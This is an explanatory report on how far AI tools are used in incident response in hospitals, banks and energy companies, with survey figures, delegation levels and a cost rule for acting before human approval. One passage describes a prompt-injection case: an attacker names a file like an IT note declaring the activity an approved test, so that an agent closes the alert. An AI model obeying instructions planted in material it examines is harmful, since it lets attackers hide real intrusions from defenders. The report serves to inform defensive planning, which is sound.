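# AI in incident response in healthcare, finance and energy: how far it is used and how much reliance is justified

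## How incident response works and where AI tools enter it

Incident response is the work an organisation does from when it confirms an attack on its computers until its services are running again. In hospitals, banks and energy companies, this is usually the job of a security operations centre (SOC), an in-house or hired team that monitors the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Software has done part of this job for decades, and large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can read and write ordinary language, have expanded what it can do. AI tools now sort alerts, reconstruct intrusions, recommend responses and, in some cases, carry them out.

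The head of an incident response team must decide how much work to hand over to AI tools while the evidence that they are reliable is still incomplete. If a tool fails to detect an attack, the attacker can continue, but a tool that disconnects a healthy system can shut down a clinic or a payment service just as an attack would.

An invented case shows where the choices arise. At 02:10 on a Sunday, an alert appears for a file server in a mid-sized hospital. It suggests ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. Several departments keep documents on the server, and the radiology system stores its finished reports there. The only analyst on shift works for an outside firm that runs the hospital's security operations centre (SOC).

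### From the alert to the restored server

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) divides incident response into detection, response and recovery. It is revision 3 of SP 800-61, the incident guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The previous revision, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review afterwards. That cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could finish handling one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new version treats preparation as part of everyday risk management and recommends that teams share lessons during the response.

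The 02:10 alert came from two pieces of software. The first, endpoint detection and response (EDR), runs on individual computers, records what happens on them, flags abnormal behaviour and can cut a machine off from the network. On the file server, it has recorded a process rewriting and renaming several hundred files a minute. The second, a security information and event management (SIEM) system, gathers logs from across a network and analyses them against rules and a baseline of normal activity, according to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) by Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC. The hospital's SIEM has matched the EDR record to a 01:48 sign-in by the backup software's account from a computer in the billing office.

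A SIEM can only check the logs it receives. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers (the machines that manage accounts and sign-ins) and so has a blind spot on the other two. Tools used later in the process, including AI tools, cannot make up for the missing logs.

At this point the hospital has what Nelson and colleagues call an adverse event, which may or may not be an incident. The team settles this in triage, by deciding which alerts are real and urgent and which it can close. The nightly backup starts at 02:00 and also touches thousands of files, so the analyst has to rule it out as the cause. The analyst opens two of the affected folders, finds a ransom note in each, and declares an incident at 02:19. How fast to move then depends on factors such as how critical the server is, how far the attack has got and how recoverable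 the data are. Nelson and colleagues think this weighing of risk and priority is perhaps the most critical decision point in the process.

Investigation means establishing the sequence of events, the machines involved and the root cause. The analyst traces the intrusion to an email attachment that someone in billing opened on Friday, and finds that the attacker has since used the backup account on two more servers. A hurried analyst could easily have stopped at the first server. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search of other likely targets can let an incident continue on them indefinitely.

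Containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading, cannot wait for the investigation to finish because the hospital is losing files every minute. The analyst could isolate the billing computer, disable the backup account or isolate the file server, but isolating the server would also cut off the emergency department's access to radiology reports. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and to state in the contract what a hired provider may do without approval. In this hospital the analyst may isolate an office computer without asking, but needs the on-call manager's consent to isolate a server, and reaches the manager by phone at 02:31.

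A third kind of software, security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), automates some of this work by running playbooks, each a programmed sequence of response steps for one kind of incident. The hospital's ransomware playbook opens a ticket, isolates the billing computer through the EDR software and sends the manager a request about the server. ASD's ACSC warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake regular behaviour for an incident, isolate the system and disrupt the service. It considers such platforms usually unsuitable for organisations without a working SIEM and an experienced security team. The same condition probably applies to an AI tool that uses the same logs.

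Removal (NIST's word is eradication) covers deleting the malware, disabling or resetting the stolen accounts and closing the attacker's way in. The team then starts recovery, but it has to check Saturday's copy for tampering before restoring anything from it, because the attacker held the backup account. It restores radiology reports first because patients depend on them. The hospital declares the incident over when it meets criteria set beforehand, and writes a report on what happened and how it responded.

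Regulation adds duties to each of these steps. An organisation may have to notify authorities and affected people, within deadlines that vary by sector and country, and Nelson and colleagues want designated individuals to contact regulators and the police. The organisation also has to keep evidence. Nelson and colleagues treat the data a team collects in an incident as evidence even where prosecution is unlikely, and they ask for a protected record of each action the responders took. That record should include a tool's queries and actions as well as the analyst's. The organisation must also keep an essential service running during the response, which for an energy company includes protecting the operation of operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines and pumps. The NIST document is voluntary outside the US federal government, and the binding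 duties come from each sector's own law.

### Four kinds of automation

Sellers use "AI" for software that works in different ways, and a single product often combines several types. Comparing how each type would handle the same night's incident makes the differences clearer.

A fixed rule is a condition written by a person, such as "if one process renames more than 200 files in a minute, raise an alert." SOAR playbooks are mostly chains of such rules. Anyone can read a rule and predict what it will do, which helps in an audit. But an attacker who encrypts 150 files a minute won't trigger this one, and a busy backup job can trigger a false alert. Hubbard (2026) observes in *The Augmented Analyst* that one unexpected input can break a playbook's whole workflow. For example, if the hospital renamed its server and nobody updated the playbook, the isolation step may fail.

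Statistical detection learns what is normal from past activity and flags departures from it, so it can catch attacks that no one foresaw. The backup account had never signed in from the billing office, so the 01:48 sign-in stands out even though no rule mentions it. But unusual activity is often harmless. A technician who logs in at night to repair a failed backup can look much like the intruder. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, attribute some of the many false alarms in SOCs to earlier anomaly detectors' failure to tell the two apart. They put the share of false alarms at up to 99 per cent in one passage and up to 80 per cent in another. Both figures are maximums taken from other publications, so neither describes a typical SOC, but the burden on analysts is clearly heavy. Statistical detection can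 also miss an attack if the attacker was already active while the software learned its baseline, because the software then treats the attack as normal.

A copilot answers questions, summarises or recommends, but takes no action itself. The analyst types a question in plain English, such as which accounts have signed in to this server in the past week, and the copilot turns it into the SIEM's query language and summarises the result. Hubbard, who teaches a course for SOC analysts at SANS, a security training organisation, describes a demonstration in which a tool suggested questions worth asking, which would help a junior analyst alone at night. His account rests on demonstrations and experience rather than measurement. A copilot may write a query that covers the wrong dates, leave the two other servers out of its summary, or state a cause that no log supports. These errors harm the hospital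 only if someone relies on them, but a person may well do so without checking at 02:15, with files disappearing.

An agent goes further by choosing its own steps and using other software to carry them out. Given the 02:10 alert, it could query the SIEM, find the odd sign-in, follow the backup account to the other servers and, if its permissions allow, disable the account and isolate all three machines before the manager has reached the phone. It could also adapt when a server has a new name. But a model's mistakes then become actions. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of research on such systems, that agents inherit the known faults of language models, including invented content, and can amplify them because each step builds on earlier ones. For example, an agent that wrongly concludes at step two that the technician's laptop is the source of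 the attack may spend the next ten steps containing the wrong machine.

Xu and colleagues also describe a weakness that fixed rules do not share. An agent may fail to distinguish its instructions from the material it examines. In an investigation, much of that material comes from the attacker. For example, an intruder could give a file a name that reads like a note from the IT department, stating that tonight's activity is an approved test and that the alert can be closed. An agent that reads the name might close the alert, while a rule that counts renamed files would be unaffected by the wording.

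### Levels of delegation

What a tool is able to do and what the hospital permits it to do are separate matters. The level of delegation is how much the hospital hands over, and there are five levels. Applied to the proposal to isolate the file server, they look like this:

- Inform: the tool shows the analyst what is happening on the server and leaves the choice of response open.
- Recommend: the tool proposes isolation, and the analyst carries it out or does not.
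- Act after approval: the tool prepares the isolation and runs it once a named person has authorised it. A rule that enforces this is an approval gate.
- Act unless stopped: the tool announces that it will isolate the server in, say, five minutes, and does so if nobody objects.
- Act and report: the tool isolates the server and tells the analyst afterwards.

Whether five minutes is long enough for someone to object under "act unless stopped" depends heavily on staffing. Staff have a real chance to object on a weekday morning, but a lone analyst who is on the phone at 02:10 may have none, and the arrangement then becomes "act and report".

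The five levels condense a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank, two researchers on human control of machines. Their scale ran from full human control to full automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. A designer can set the level separately for each, so a single rating of a tool's overall autonomy is not useful. The hospital, for example, might let an agent collect logs and trace the intrusion alone but only recommend containment. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and in this example the analyst's job becomes checking the agent's investigation.

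Mohsin and colleagues have since proposed a five-level scale for SOCs, from manual to fully autonomous, and they too tie the level to the task, its complexity and its risk. They illustrate the scale in a simulated environment, so their work is better evidence of how a SOC could organise delegation than of how well any level works in a live hospital.

Closing an alert is an action, though product descriptions tend to blur this. A tool that "only does triage" but closes alerts without human review is working at the "act and report" level, and its decision determines whether anyone responds at all. If it had closed the 02:10 alert as a backup job, an approval gate on containment would have made no difference.

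### Counting the errors

Suppose the hospital lets a tool triage 1,000 alerts, and specialists later re-examine every one. The numbers are invented.

| | Real attack | Harmless activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool escalates the alert | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| Tool closes the alert | 2 | 953 | 955 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of escalated alerts that were real attacks, here 18 of 45, or 40 per cent. Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool escalated, here 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. The two real attacks that the tool closed are missed attacks, or false negatives. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 alerts that the tool sorted correctly, was 97.1 per cent. Accuracy is almost no help in judging a triage tool, because real attacks are so scarce that a tool that closed every alert unread would score 98 per cent.

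Precision and recall trade off against each other. If the hospital sets the tool to escalate more alerts, it will probably catch one or both of the missed attacks, but the analyst will have more false alarms to work through. Recall is also much harder to measure, because someone has to look through the 955 closed alerts rather than the 45 escalated ones. Even then, the table leaves out any attack that never raised an alert, perhaps because it took place on a server whose logs the SIEM did not receive. Such attacks also count as missed, and just one would lower the true recall to 18 of 21, about 86 per cent.

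Wrong actions should be counted separately because precision and recall in triage don't measure them. A wrong action is a response that the team should not have taken, or one that hit the wrong system or came at the wrong time. If an analyst dismisses a false alarm after two minutes, only that time is lost, but the response to a correctly identified attack can still be wrong. Suppose the tool isolates a computer in 20 of the 45 escalated cases. In four of them the activity was harmless, and in another the attack was real but the tool isolated the wrong server. Five of its 20 actions, or a quarter, were therefore wrong.

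## How widely AI is used in healthcare, finance and energy

Most security teams now use AI in some form. Only about a third have made it a defined part of their work, and far fewer let it act on its own. Published adoption figures range from about a third of organisations to nearly all of them, largely because the surveys measured different things.

### Why the figures run from 34 to 94 per cent

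Suppose an analyst at a bank sometimes pastes a confusing log entry into a chatbot, but the bank has no written procedure for this and doesn't let any AI tool isolate a computer or disable an account. The bank could truthfully tell a surveyor that its security team uses AI, but not that AI is part of the team's procedures or acts without approval.

The highest figure comes from the broadest question. Arctic Wolf (2026), which sells outsourced security monitoring, surveyed 1,350 security and IT decision-makers and reported that 94 per cent of organisations use large language models. That figure is not limited to security work, so it may include companies that use a chatbot only to draft marketing emails.

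Three 2026 reports give figures of just under 80 per cent for AI use in security work. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reported that 79 per cent of respondents used AI or machine learning. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, found 78 per cent in a separate survey for SANS, a training organisation. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), from Darktrace, which sells AI-based security software, gives 77 per cent for generative AI, the kind that produces text and other content.

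Estimates of use also depend heavily on whether trials count. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reported that 40 per cent of 250 security leaders and practitioners were running AI in their SOC and another 56 per cent were evaluating or piloting it. Counting evaluations and pilots as use would raise the figure to 96 per cent.

Surveys that ask narrower questions report lower figures. Crowley found that 36 per cent of respondents had made AI a defined part of SOC operations, and only 14 per cent of Darktrace's respondents let AI take some remedial actions independently. The gap between broad and narrow measures of use is wider still in operational technology (OT). Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 87.7 per cent of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security, while 5.0 per cent had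 agents in production.

Most of the sector figures come from two older surveys. Arctic Wolf (2025) surveyed nearly 2,000 IT and security decision-makers, and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported the results by industry. The Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS, 2025) asked healthcare security staff what their organisations used AI for, and 34 per cent named cybersecurity.

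| Survey | Question | Result | Sample and date | Sponsor or publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Wolf, 2026 | Does the organisation use large language models? Is AI central to its security operations strategy? | 94%; 14% | 1,350 decision-makers; published July 2026 | Arctic Wolf |
| Crowley | Is AI or machine learning a defined part of SOC operations? | 36% yes; 43% use it outside the defined workflow | 444 security staff; published June 2026 | SANS; sponsors include Horizon3.ai |
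| Bromiley | Does the organisation actively use AI in its security strategy? | 78% | 536 security and IT staff; published July 2026 | SANS; 14 sponsors, including Microsoft, Google and Arctic Wolf |
| Darktrace | How much autonomy does AI have in the SOC? | 14% acts independently; 70% acts with approval; 13% only recommends | 1,540 leaders and practitioners; October to November 2025 | Darktrace |
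| Kohgadai | Does the team run AI in its SOC today? | 40% yes; 56% evaluating or piloting | 250 leaders and practitioners; published August 2026 | Prophet Security |
| Arctic Wolf, 2025 | Has the organisation brought AI into its cybersecurity programme? | 73% overall; 82% in finance; 59% in energy | Nearly 2,000 decision-makers; published August 2025 | Arctic Wolf |
| Nozomi Networks | How far has the organisation got with agents for OT security? | 5.0% in production; 16.2% in pilots | Sample size not in the release; published July 2026 | Nozomi Networks, BlastWave and Industrial Cyber |
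| HIMSS | What does the organisation use AI for? | 34% named cybersecurity | 273 healthcare security staff; November to December 2024 | HIMSS |

The questions in the table are paraphrases. Companies that sell security products or services paid for or sponsored seven of these eight surveys. For example, SANS Institute (2026) lists Arctic Wolf among the sponsors of Bromiley's survey, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security. This doesn't make the numbers false, but people who agree to answer questions about AI in security are probably more interested in it than those who don't, and all 536 of Bromiley's respondents worked for organisations that were already adopting AI or planning to. His 78 per cent therefore probably overstates use across the industry.

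### How deeply security teams use it

Crowley's 79 per cent combines the 36 per cent of respondents who had made AI a defined part of their operations with the 43 per cent who used it outside the defined workflow. The remaining 21 per cent either worked for organisations that prohibit the tools or did not know.

The 43 per cent matter for incident response because a team may have no rule about who checks a tool's output when an analyst investigates with one that is not in the written procedure. The tool's queries may also be missing from the protected record of responders' actions that NIST asks for. Crowley worries about analysts who produce results they cannot validate.

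Bromiley reports that AI use rose from 50 per cent in 2025 to 78 per cent in 2026, but much of this use is shallow. Among respondents who used AI, 21 per cent were still experimenting and 33 per cent had deployed it but did not consider it essential. Another 27 per cent described a mature deployment in daily operations, 11 per cent called AI mission-critical, and 7 per cent described it as fully autonomous, with very little oversight.

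The last three groups add up to 45 per cent of users, or about 35 per cent of all respondents, which is very close to Crowley's 36 per cent. The match may be partly luck because the two questions are different, but "about a third" seems a fair estimate of how many security teams had built AI into their regular work by mid-2026. The fully autonomous group is 5 or 6 per cent of all respondents.

AI use has also shifted from spotting unusual activity towards working out what happened. Anomaly detection was the most common use in Bromiley's 2025 survey, at 53 per cent. A year later incident investigation led with 47 per cent, and anomaly detection had fallen to 39 per cent, level with automated incident response. A team whose playbook opens a ticket and then waits for approval might well have reported this as automated incident response, so the share that lets AI contain attacks could be lower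 than 39 per cent.

Reported problems have increased along with use. Sixty-three per cent of Bromiley's respondents described significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45 per cent. They complained mostly of false alarms, failures to recognise new threats, and confident answers that were wrong. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor commenting on the results, doubts that the tools have got worse and thinks that teams now use them heavily enough for the faults to show. He may be right, but testing this would require data on how heavily each team used its tools, which Bromiley did not collect.

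About two-thirds said that AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past 12 months. It had happened one to five times for 23 per cent, six to ten times for 20 per cent, and more than ten times for 22 per cent. These counts don't give an error rate because the total number of suggestions is missing, and ten bad suggestions would be a good record out of 10,000 but a poor one out of 50. The counts also leave out bad guidance that nobody noticed, such as a real attack closed as harmless, so the true numbers are probably higher.

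It is harder to tell how much teams gain from AI. The Hacker News (2026) published an article about the 2026 report from SOC-CMM, a scheme for rating the maturity of security operations centres (SOCs). The article is by Conifers, which sells AI tools to SOCs. According to Conifers, roughly 200 SOCs responded between late January and mid-March 2026. About 10 per cent said AI had delivered excellent value and 19 per cent good value, while the other 71 per cent reported some value or none. Conifers treats that 71 per cent as a single disappointing group, although getting some value is different from getting none.

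Conifers' explanation is that most SOCs bought separate AI features that don't share information. It sells a product that connects such features, and it offers no figures to show that the satisfied 10 per cent have connected theirs. It also cites a 118 per cent rise in the use of agents in a year without giving a starting point, and an increase from only 5 to 11 per cent of SOCs would be growth of 120 per cent. *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes* (2026), a thread on SOC-CMM's forum, opens with a caution that the year-on-year results are still relatively short-term. Conifers chose which results to repeat, so anyone relying on them should check SOC-CMM's report first.

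Other surveys give mixed evidence on how useful AI is. In SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025), AI and machine learning ranked last for user satisfaction. But 72 per cent of the teams already running AI in Kohgadai's survey said they had cut the time they spend investigating alerts by at least a quarter. Both could be true, because a tool can save analysts time and still be unpleasant to check. Kohgadai also found that 46 per cent of the teams that built their own AI tools had since scrapped or replaced them. All of these findings rest on respondents' own estimates, which are much weaker evidence than tests on cases with known answers.

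### Finance

Finance probably uses AI in security more than healthcare or energy does. In Arctic Wolf's 2025 survey, 82 per cent of respondents in financial services said their organisations had implemented it, compared with an average of 73 per cent. The financial services figure was the highest of any industry that Cybersecurity Dive listed.

The size of the lead is less certain. Cybersecurity Dive also reported 82 per cent for the United States and 59 per cent for the Nordic countries, the same gap as between finance and energy. If a larger share of finance respondents than energy respondents were American, some of the difference between sectors would be due to country. Separating the two effects would require a breakdown by sector within each country.

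The question was also very broad. Security products have used statistical detection, a form of AI, for years. A bank that bought such a product long before large language models existed could truthfully answer yes, as could a bank that lets an agent disable accounts. The 82 per cent figure therefore gives little idea of how many banks use copilots or agents in incident response.

Better evidence for finance may be fairly easy to get. Crowley's 444 respondents included 71 from banking and finance, the second-largest group, and SANS has promised to release the anonymized responses. Researchers could then count how many of the 71 have made AI a defined part of their operations. With so few people, chance alone could shift the result by about 11 percentage points either way, but the question would be more precise than Arctic Wolf's. A central bank or financial supervisor could get even better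 evidence by requiring every firm it oversees to answer a survey, since the result would not depend on who was willing to take part.

### Energy

Energy had the lowest share of any industry in Cybersecurity Dive's report, at 59 per cent, just below government and the military at 60 per cent. Arctic Wolf's researchers suggested that industries where a disruption can endanger lives prefer to let others try new technology first. This is plausible, given the harm a wrong action could do in a power plant, but it is the researchers' interpretation. It is also unclear which sector the figure covers, because SecurityBrief UK, another trade outlet, gives the 59 per cent for utilities, which usually include water companies and exclude oil producers.

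An energy company also has to protect two kinds of system, its office network and its operational technology (OT). The office network is much like a bank's, and the company can use the same AI tools on it. An energy company that answered yes to Arctic Wolf's question could have meant only its office network.

The survey that Nozomi Networks publicised in July 2026 is specifically about OT. Takepoint Research, an analyst firm specialising in industrial cybersecurity, conducted it, and *State of AI in OT Cybersecurity 2026* (Nozomi Networks, 2026) gives the full results. In addition to the 5.0 per cent with agents in production, 16.2 per cent were running a pilot or proof of concept. AI of any kind was most common in threat detection and alerting (33.8 per cent), followed by network monitoring (31.5 per cent), while 22.2 per cent used it for incident response and triage.

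These figures cover industry in general, since factories and other plants also use OT. The press release does not give the number of respondents or the share who work in energy. Takepoint also collected answers through a form on the website of Industrial Cyber, a trade publication and one of the sponsors (Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026)), so the respondents are likely to follow the subject more closely than most plant operators.

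Only 11.9 per cent of respondents had formally mapped and reviewed which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations, but 21.2 per cent had agents in a pilot or in production. If both percentages are shares of the same respondents, at least 9 per cent were trying or using agents without having done that mapping. Some of those agents may only read logs, in which case skipping the mapping would do little harm, but the company can't be sure without doing it.

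Many SOCs monitor only part of the OT, or none of it. In Crowley's survey, 45 per cent of respondents said that their SOC monitors equipment such as industrial control systems and smart sensors at least partly, and 16 per cent said it covers all such systems at risk. As with missing logs, an AI tool in the SOC cannot make up for equipment that the SOC does not monitor.

### Healthcare

The evidence is weakest for healthcare. The HIMSS figure of 34 per cent is for late 2024, almost two years ago, and in Bromiley's surveys the use of AI in security rose by 28 percentage points between 2025 and 2026. The share in healthcare is very probably higher now, but the HIMSS data do not show by how much.

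The HIMSS figure covers more than hospitals. Only half of the 273 respondents worked for healthcare providers. Another 18 per cent worked for vendors and 13 per cent for consulting firms, with the rest in government, universities, insurers and other bodies. HIMSS reports one result for all of them, although a software company that sells to hospitals may have a much larger security team than a rural clinic.

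Some respondents may not have known the answer. Only 31 per cent said their organisations actively monitor AI use across their systems, while 52 per cent said they do not and 17 per cent were unsure. If an organisation does not monitor AI use, the 34 per cent probably does not include its analysts' private use of chatbots. HIMSS also found that 30 per cent of organisations allow AI without formal restrictions, so such use could be common.

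Newer work in the sector has focused on other questions. Censinet's *2026 Healthcare Cybersecurity & AI Benchmarking Study Executive Summary* (2026) covers 54 healthcare organisations and describes AI adoption as outpacing the systems that govern it. This supports HIMSS's finding of weak oversight but does not help estimate how many hospitals use AI to handle attacks.

### What organisations let AI do

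Darktrace's question on autonomy comes closest to separating tools that recommend from tools that act. Thirteen per cent of respondents said that AI in their SOC only recommends, 70 per cent said it can act once a person approves, and 14 per cent said it can act independently, including some remedial actions. Requiring approval is therefore by far the most common stated arrangement. In the same survey, 67 per cent said they use agentic AI, so most of these organisations must be withholding permission for it to act alone.

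Darktrace asked for one rating for the whole SOC, although the AI's autonomy can differ by task. A team that lets AI block a suspicious internet address on its own but requires approval before it disables an account could reasonably choose either of the top two answers. The highest rating also combines "act unless stopped" with "act and report". A respondent who thinks of action as isolating computers might say that a tool only makes recommendations, even if it closes alerts without human review.

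In other surveys too, trust in AI is much lower than use. In Arctic Wolf's 2026 survey, 53 per cent of decision-makers trusted AI to take narrow actions such as blocking a malicious address at a firewall. The company attributes the reluctance to fear that a false alarm would trigger the block.

Bromiley asked which security decisions people would be confident leaving to AI without human involvement. Threat classification was the most common choice, at 49 per cent, followed by incident response at 37 per cent and confirming that a threat is real at 30 per cent. It is odd that more people chose response than confirmation, because a response is only right if the threat is real. Some respondents may have been thinking of routine responses to attacks that a person had already confirmed.

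Executives and analysts disagree about how independently AI can act. Among chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives in charge of an organisation's security, 18 per cent told Darktrace that AI can act independently, compared with 9 per cent of threat analysts. Only 5 per cent of CISOs said that AI merely recommends actions, compared with 27 per cent of analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives are more easily taken in by vendors' claims. Another possibility is that executives are describing what a contract permits, while analysts see what the tool does during their shifts.

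The overall result of Darktrace's survey leans towards the managers' view because most participants held leadership roles, while operators, analysts and incident responders made up about 8 per cent of the sample. If more analysts had answered, the 14 per cent would probably have been lower.

Bromiley found a similar gap over governance. Asked whether their organisation has a formal programme for managing AI risk, half of 57 senior leaders said yes, but only 36 per cent of practitioners did. With 57 leaders, the 50 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true gap might be small. The leaders and practitioners may also have worked for different employers.

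Executives sometimes give a less favourable account than practitioners, though. Only one of the leaders in Bromiley's survey who used AI called it mission-critical, compared with 11 per cent of practitioners. Rapid7's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026), a survey of 500 security professionals by the research firm Omdia, found that executives were 1.6 times as likely as practitioners to be highly concerned about AI governance. Someone who wants to know what AI is permitted to do in a particular SOC should therefore check the tool's permission settings and ask night-shift staff as well as the CISO.

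### AI inside an outsourced service

Many organisations get AI security tools through a company that monitors their systems rather than buying them directly. Crowley lists round-the-clock monitoring among the most commonly outsourced SOC functions. The outside firm often covers nights and weekends, or triages alerts and passes on only those that seem to need attention. Nearly half of respondents in Endeavor Business Intelligence's *Endeavor B2B Cybersecurity in Healthcare Pulse Survey 2025* (2025) combined in-house and outsourced security expertise.

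This can hide AI use from the organisation that depends on it. In the invented hospital case, an outside firm runs the SOC. Suppose that firm adopts a tool that reads every alert and closes most of them. The hospital still receives a handful of escalated alerts each week, and it cannot tell whether a tool or an analyst closed the others. If HIMSS asked the hospital's IT director whether the hospital uses AI for cybersecurity, the director could honestly answer no.

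Surveys can also overstate AI use. A provider may advertise its service as AI-powered when the AI only writes the monthly summary, and a client who relies on that advertising may report using AI. The net effect of these errors is unknown. The hidden share could easily grow, however, since 85 per cent of Darktrace's respondents prefer to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service. In a survey by Rapid7, which sells managed detection and response that uses AI, 86 per cent wanted such a service.

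Clients could find out by asking their suppliers, but many do not check closely. Bromiley found that 69 per cent of organisations assess their suppliers' AI risks. Of those, 47 per cent also trust suppliers to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. HIMSS found that 31 per cent of healthcare organisations had fully implemented a formal programme for managing supplier risk, and 24 per cent had none.

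Outsourcing also means that one mistake can affect many organizations at once. If a provider serves 50 hospitals and changes the threshold at which its tool closes alerts, all 50 may start missing the same kind of attack on the same day. A survey of those hospitals would count 50 separate decisions about AI, even though the provider made a single decision for all of them.

### What the figures cannot tell a buyer

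Several figures in these surveys are not comparable. Arctic Wolf's headline figure was 73 per cent in 2025 for AI in cybersecurity and 94 per cent in 2026 for language models anywhere in the organisation, so the difference does not measure growth. HIMSS's 34 per cent for healthcare and the 82 per cent for finance come from surveys with different questions, dates and types of respondent, so the 48-point gap does not show how far healthcare is behind. The 14 per cent in both Darktrace's survey and Arctic Wolf's 2026 survey is a coincidence, because Darktrace asked what AI is allowed to do and Arctic Wolf asked how central it is to respondents' strategy.

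A larger gap is that none of these figures measures how many alerts AI closes without anyone reading them, how many containment actions it carries out in hospitals, banks or energy companies, or how often staff have to reverse those actions. An energy company whose AI blocked one internet address last year and a bank whose AI isolates 40 computers a week could both tell Darktrace that AI acts independently.

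Many organisations probably could not supply those numbers yet. Time and cost savings were the most common measure of success among Bromiley's respondents, at 45 per cent. Only 25 per cent tracked the AI's recall, and 17 per cent tracked its false-positive rate. A team that measures only time saved could rate a tool highly even if it wrongly closes alerts about real attacks.

Some of the data needed for a better count exists. Forty-one per cent of Bromiley's respondents run AI analyses in parallel with their traditional systems, which lets them see where the two disagree. A more useful survey would ask each SOC for one month's records of the alerts that AI closed without a person reading them, the containment actions it ran with and without approval, and the actions that staff later undid. It would also have to ask outside providers for these records, since in many hospitals only the providers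 hold them.

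## Sorting response actions by the cost of error and the cost of delay

The right level of delegation depends on the task, so a security team has to decide, for each possible action, whether a tool may take it before a person reviews it. If a tool mistakenly disconnects a receptionist's laptop, someone loses an hour's work, but if the mistake is to disconnect the server that nurses use to check doses, a patient may go without a drug.

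### What makes an action risky

Four things matter most in sorting response actions: how easily staff can reverse the action, how many systems it affects, what it does to the essential service, and how much time the attack leaves to decide.

Teams easily overestimate how reversible an action is, because undoing a command does not undo what happened in the meantime. An analyst can release a server from isolation in seconds, but a patient may have missed a dose while it was offline. Other actions are technically hard to undo. Wiping an infected computer destroys evidence along with the malware, and changing the password of an account that programs use breaks those programs until someone enters the new password in each one.

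A single command can affect many systems. In the invented hospital case, disabling the backup account stops backups on every server that relies on it. A firewall rule that blocks one outside address may cut off a supplier that shares the address with the attacker.

How a response action affects the essential service depends on what people use the machine for, which may not be clear from its name. A laptop listed in the inventory as office equipment may be the one a pharmacist uses to approve chemotherapy orders. A tool that relies on an outdated inventory would treat it like any other laptop.

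The time available is the difference between how long the attacker needs to do more serious damage and how long a person needs to decide. In the hospital case, the analyst took 21 minutes from the alert to reach the manager. At 300 files a minute, the attacker would have encrypted 6,300 files in that time. On a weekday morning, the same decision might take two minutes, enough time for the attacker to encrypt 600 files.

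Isolating a machine from the network is a good action to compare across sectors because the consequences differ even though the command is nearly identical. The entries below are typical cases, and a particular hospital or power plant could differ.

| System to isolate | Undoing it | Who depends on it | Effect on the essential service | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop (any sector) | Seconds to reconnect | One employee | Usually none | High, because attackers often enter through a laptop and move on |
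| Medication server (hospital) | Minutes to reconnect, hours to copy in paper records | Every ward that orders drugs through it | Late, missed or repeated doses | High once files are being lost |
| Payment gateway (bank) | Minutes to reconnect, possibly days to settle disputed payments | Shops and their customers | Card payments fail | High while fraudulent payments are going out |
| Control-room workstation (energy) | Minutes to reconnect, much longer if the plant has to restart | Operators, and everyone the plant supplies | Operators may lose their view of the equipment or control over it | Depends on whether the attacker can send commands to the equipment |

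The laptop clearly ranks lowest. The payment gateway probably comes next because a bank can repay most of the losses, although a customer who can't buy fuel or medicine suffers more than a financial loss. The medication server ranks higher because the harm may be physical.

Isolating a control-room workstation is the hardest action to rank. Turbines and pumps usually have local controllers that keep running when an operator's screen fails, and a control room with a second working screen may lose very little. But if the workstation is the only one that can open a valve, isolating it by mistake could turn a minor fault into a shutdown. The action therefore goes at the top of the ranking until the plant's engineers have checked which is true of their plant.

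### A rule for acting before a person answers

A simple calculation can turn these comparisons into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real and the proposed action would stop it, *C* the cost of a wrong action, and *D* the damage the organisation avoids by acting now instead of waiting for a person.

If the tool acts at once, it causes a needless loss only when the alert was false, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it waits, the organisation suffers the extra damage only when the attack was real, so the expected loss is *p* × *D*. Acting at once is better when

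*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

The formula leaves out the disruption from isolating a machine that really is under attack, because the person would have isolated it a little later anyway. It also assumes that the person decides correctly.

With invented costs in dollars, the thresholds differ enormously:

| System to isolate | Cost of a wrong action (*C*) | Damage avoided by not waiting (*D*) | Act at once if *p* exceeds |
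|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 200 | 50,000 | 0.4% |
| Medication server | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 33% |
| Control-room workstation | 5,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 71% |

A tool that isolates laptops would break even with 250 wrong isolations for every right one. The break-even ratio would be two wrong to one right for the medication server, and two wrong to five right for the workstation.

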